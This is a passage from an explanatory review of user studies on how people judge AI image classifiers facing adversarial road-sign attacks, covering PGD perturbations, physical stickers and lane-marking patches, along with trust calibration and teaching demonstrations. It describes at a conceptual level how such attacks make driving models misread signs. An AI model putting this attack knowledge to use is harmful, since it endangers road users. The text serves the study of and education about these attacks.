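But at 4.15 out of 5, people still agreed that the machine would recognise the altered sign. Garcia and colleagues call this a large overestimate, because Eykholt and colleagues had reported 0% accuracy on signs altered in this way. Knowing more about AI didn't seem to help. People who said they understood AI better rated the machine slightly higher on the original sign, but their ratings for the altered one were not reliably different from anyone else's. People who trusted AI more for self-driving cars were more confident that it would recognise the altered sign (a correlation of 0.27).

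The size of the overestimate is uncertain, even with the correct answer given as 0%. An attacker computes a film like this against a particular classifier. It may fool others too, since models trained for the same task often share weaknesses, but the paper reports no test of its own picture on any classifier. A student who thought a car on sale in 2022 could read a stop sign through a coloured film may have been right about that car. The survey is better evidence that people don't expect this kind of failure than of how wrong their ratings were.

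### Eleven signs and three alterations

Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, used many more pictures but fewer participants. They recruited 230 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. After removing those who had no driving licence, failed an attention check or seemed to have automated their answers, they analysed responses from the remaining 166, who were 37 years old on average and had about 16 years of driving experience.

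The researchers took two pictures each of 11 signs, including stop, yield and roundabout signs, and made three altered versions of each picture. One alteration used projected gradient descent (PGD), the multi-step version of the fast gradient sign method. Participants rated all 88 images on a scale from 1 to 7, once for themselves and once for "current AI technology".

| Version | What a person sees | Average rating, self and AI combined |
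|---|---|---|
| Original | A normal sign | 6.16 |
| PGD attack | Almost no difference | 6.16 |
| Physical attack | A visible pattern over the sign | 6.15 |
| Scrambled | The sign's pixels in random order | 2.54 |

People rated AI slightly below themselves overall (5.18 versus 5.33), and this gap didn't depend reliably on the type of alteration. They rated AI about 6 out of 7 on both kinds of attacked sign.

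The ratings suggest that people judge the machine's vision by their own. They assume it can read any sign they can, perhaps a little less well, and expect it to fail when the pixels are too scrambled for them to read. This rule is reasonable in everyday driving, where fog, darkness and trees in front of signs cause problems for cameras and eyes alike. People therefore have little reason to doubt it, even though it fails for adversarial perturbations.

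Garcia and colleagues had expected people to overrate AI most on the PGD images, but participants didn't. Those images were a poor test of the idea, because someone who can't see the change has no reason to rate the altered sign differently, whatever they know about attacks. A specialist shown one without a label would probably also give it a 6 or 7. The physical attack is a fairer test of beliefs, because people could at least see that the sign looked odd.

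The two surveys disagree on visible attacks. The students lowered their AI ratings for the altered stop sign, while the older drivers hardly did. One possible reason is that the students saw only two pictures, so the film stood out. The drivers made 176 ratings in sessions averaging 55 minutes, and a coloured pattern may have looked trivial after a few scrambled signs. The researchers list fatigue as a limitation.

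### Which display could correct the mistake?

A noise picture alone wouldn't correct this belief, and an unlabeled image comparison might even strengthen it, because viewers would see two stop signs they can easily read.

Viewers also need to see the model's answers, with "stop" under the original sign and "speed limit" under the altered one. The random-noise control described earlier, in this case a third sign that the model still labels "stop", would help keep them from concluding that any dirt or graffiti will fool the car. If viewers guess each label before seeing it, anyone who assumed the model would answer as they do will find out that it doesn't.

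Neither survey by Garcia and colleagues tested a display like this. Both asked people to rate pictures without showing them a model's answers, so the results reflect what people believed before any teaching. After seeing a display that works, people should rate the machine lower than before on attacked signs they hadn't already seen, and still rate it highly on signs that are clean or merely dirty.

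### Watching a car make the mistake

Zhang, Chen and Xiong showed people a successful attack in *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, presented at a vehicle-security symposium in 2023. They surveyed 100 American car owners online about a car with Level 3 automation, which drives itself in some conditions but can prompt the driver to take over.

Participants first rated AI on pictures of a stop sign and a road, each in a clean and an attacked version. The attacked road had a dirty-looking patch, designed to mislead the software that finds the lane markings. People gave AI lower ratings on the attacked pictures, but the averages stayed above 4, the midpoint of the seven-point scale. Participants were more optimistic about the road than about the stop sign.

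Each person then watched one of two simulated drives, each about 11 seconds long. In the dirty-road video, which 43 people saw, the car swerves left and hits an oncoming truck. In the stop-sign video, which the other 57 saw, the car fails to recognise the sign and overshoots it, but there is no collision.

Most viewers of the stop-sign video missed what had gone wrong. The researchers counted 54 of the 57 who wrote that the car had stopped at the sign, but that may be too high because they also counted 13 who wrote that the AI hadn't stopped or that a human had stepped in. Only three mentioned that something was wrong with the sign itself, and 25 seemed not to understand why a driver would need to take over.

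The crash was much easier to notice. Of its 43 viewers, 28 blamed a malfunction, error or confusion in the AI. Several thought the patch was ice, which is a sensible guess because ice is much more common on an ordinary road than a patch of dirt designed as an attack. On average, neither group believed that an attack had caused what they saw.

Zhang and colleagues also asked people whether they would take over the driving in the situation they had watched. Agreement was higher after the crash. People stated these intentions at a computer, already knowing how the drive ended, so their answers may not predict how quickly they would grab a steering wheel.

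The researchers gave no warning during the videos, so the study can't establish whether one would help. Instead, they asked people what information they would want. After the crash video, 34 of 43 people wanted an alert, 20 wanted the car to explain its decisions and 11 wanted to be asked to take over. After the stop-sign video, 20 of 57 wanted the car to point out the sign and 19 wanted an alert.

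Some of these requests depend on the car detecting its own mistakes. One person wanted it to chime and say that it couldn't detect part of the road ahead. But a successful attack can leave a model very confident in the wrong answer, and then nothing would trigger the chime. The warning would have to come from another source, such as a map that marks a stop sign where the camera detects none.

In *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues put people in a driving simulator and varied the type of attack, how reliable the car was and whether drivers received an explanation. The benefit of explanations appeared to depend on the type of attack, but the abstract reports this only as a preliminary result and gives no figures.

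### Lower trust and better-placed trust

Zhang and colleagues measured trust in self-driving AI at the start and end of the survey. Trust diverged between the two groups, and people who had seen the crash ended up less trusting than those who had seen the stop-sign video. The effect was large (a partial eta squared of about 0.17, calculated from the published test result). Worry about the technology also rose, mainly in the crash group. Both videos showed a successful attack, so the crash seems to have mattered more than the attack did. Most of the crash viewers did not realize that anyone had tampered with the road.

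A fall in trust is therefore a poor measure of how well a demonstration works. Suppose a car passes 100 signs, 10 of which someone has altered. It reads the 90 clean signs correctly and the 10 altered ones wrongly. At each of the 100 signs, the driver can rely on the car or check the sign.

| Driver (invented figures) | Relies on the car at clean signs | Relies on the car at altered signs | Total |
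|---|---|---|---|
| Before any demonstration | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100 |
| After a frightening demonstration | 45 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 50 |
| After a useful demonstration | 81 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 83 |

A trust questionnaire would probably record the largest change after the frightening demonstration. But the driver who saw it relies on the car at half of the clean signs and half of the altered ones, so they are no better at choosing when to check. After the useful demonstration, the driver relies on the car at 90% of the clean signs and only 20% of the altered ones. A teacher should hope for this gap of 70 percentage points, even though overall trust has barely dropped.

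Nobody could achieve that gap if the alterations were invisible. People could then place their trust better only by judging the situation instead of the sign. For example, a driver might let the camera read parking signs but keep watching the road at junctions, where a mistake could kill someone.

An experiment with real attacks on an image classifier shows how people can misplace their trust. Lu, Li and colleagues, in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2023), analysed results from 225 online workers who sorted photographs of birds into nine categories. For each photograph, the workers gave their own answer, saw the model's answer and then made a final choice. The researchers used PGD to attack the model on five of the first 16 photographs and none of the last ten, all of which the model classified correctly.

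Some participants saw attacks on randomly chosen photographs, and others saw them on photographs that people find easy. The second group agreed with the model less often over the last ten photographs (p = 0.031), although the effect was small (eta squared = 0.021). They also reported lower trust, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.07). The model was right about all ten photographs, so any final answer that differed from the model's was wrong. The earlier attacks had therefore made this group less accurate on unattacked photographs.

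Every group encountered attacks, so the experiment can't measure how far trust fell compared with no attack. Lu and colleagues also weren't trying to teach anyone about perturbations. Still, the finding about easy photographs matters for displays, because people who explain attacks choose pictures that everyone can recognise. A panda labelled "gibbon" may damage trust more than an obscure warbler labelled as another warbler, even if the attack is the same.

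### When the error comes last

Two other studies measured trust in AI systems that made mistakes. Neither used adversarial images, so they can only suggest how an attack demonstration might affect trust.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed each of 364 online participants a simulated classifier's answers for 14 images. Each participant played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social-media moderator protecting children. The classifier made either no mistakes or one false alarm, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The mistake was either severe or minor, and came first, last or at a random point. Afterwards, participants rated their trust once, from 1 to 5.

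Average trust was 3.03 in the high-severity groups and 3.27 in the low-severity groups. The difference was larger when the mistake came last, with trust averaging 2.72 if it was severe and 3.35 if it was minor. One participant wrote, "It ‘only’ made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

The paper reports a partial eta squared of 0.04 for severity, for timing and for the two combined. Recalculating from its test results gives about 0.01 for severity, 0.06 for timing and 0.04 for the two combined, so severity alone had a smaller effect than reported.

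The clearest comparison was among the military operators, where people who saw a severe mistake at the end trusted the classifier 0.85 points less than a matching group who saw none. The comparisons among the moderators weren't significant. Freel and colleagues conclude that people forgive less when the stakes are high, but their overall analysis found no significant effect involving the role people played. Each of the 16 groups also had only about 23 people. Two groups of moderators who saw no mistakes differed by about 0.27 points, which gives some idea of how much the averages could vary by chance.

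If the timing effect carries over to attacks, the order of a lesson could change how much trust students report on a questionnaire. Students who see a misread stop sign at the end would report less trust than students who see it first and then see the model read ordinary signs correctly, even though both groups saw the same evidence. Measuring trust again a few days later would help show whether the difference lasts.

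### When people go looking for faults

People who search for an AI system's faults can come to trust it more. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to check a chatbot for problematic, questionable or unfair answers. Participants held 551 conversations with it on topics they chose, and flagged any problems. Afterwards, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy on average than before, whether or not they had found a fault. Trust could rise quickly even among people who had been sceptical at the start, though the abstract does not give the size of the increase.

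Participants often failed to find the problems they expected. According to *Rethinking the "Charisma Trap" in Human-AI Interaction*, a University of Maryland article about the study, many people treated their trick questions as an audit and took a lack of errors as a sign that the AI was reliable. They tended to check for obvious problems, such as political favouritism or instructions for crimes, and could miss subtler bias. A professional tone, fast replies and the mere presence of citations also reassured them.

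This explains why an unsuccessful search might raise trust, but not why trust also rose among people who found faults. They may have weighed one bad answer against many useful ones. Spending time with a helpful chatbot might also raise trust by itself. To check this, researchers would need to compare these participants with people who chatted for as long without looking for problems.

This result suggests a risk in letting beginners try to fool an image classifier. Someone who scribbles on a picture of a stop sign and still gets the answer "stop" may decide that the model is hard to fool, even though scribbles are a poor test of how it handles a calculated perturbation. Viewers who already trust the model, and so most need to see it fail, may also be the least inclined to look for failures. Tolsdorf and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more at the start were less likely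 to flag problems.

### When every attack succeeds

Most demonstrations avoid that problem by showing only attacks that work. A teacher might try an attack on 40 photographs, find that it fools the model on 10 and show the class only those 10. The pupils see every attack succeed, when the real success rate was 25%.

Even an accurate success rate doesn't measure how often anyone carries out an attack. In a hypothetical town, cars read 10,000 signs in a day. Someone has altered two of those signs, and the attack works on one. The cars also misread 50 clean signs because of glare, dirt or an awkward angle. Only one of the 51 misread signs results from an attack, so a pupil who left the lesson believing that attacks are the usual cause of such mistakes would be wrong.

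These figures are invented. Even rare attacks could do harm, because an attacker can choose the busiest junction and one altered sign could mislead every car that runs the same model. But pupils can't judge how common or dangerous attacks are from successful examples alone. The teacher could at least write the number of failed attempts beside the successful ones, and explain that the lesson shows what an attack can do, not how common attacks are on the roads.
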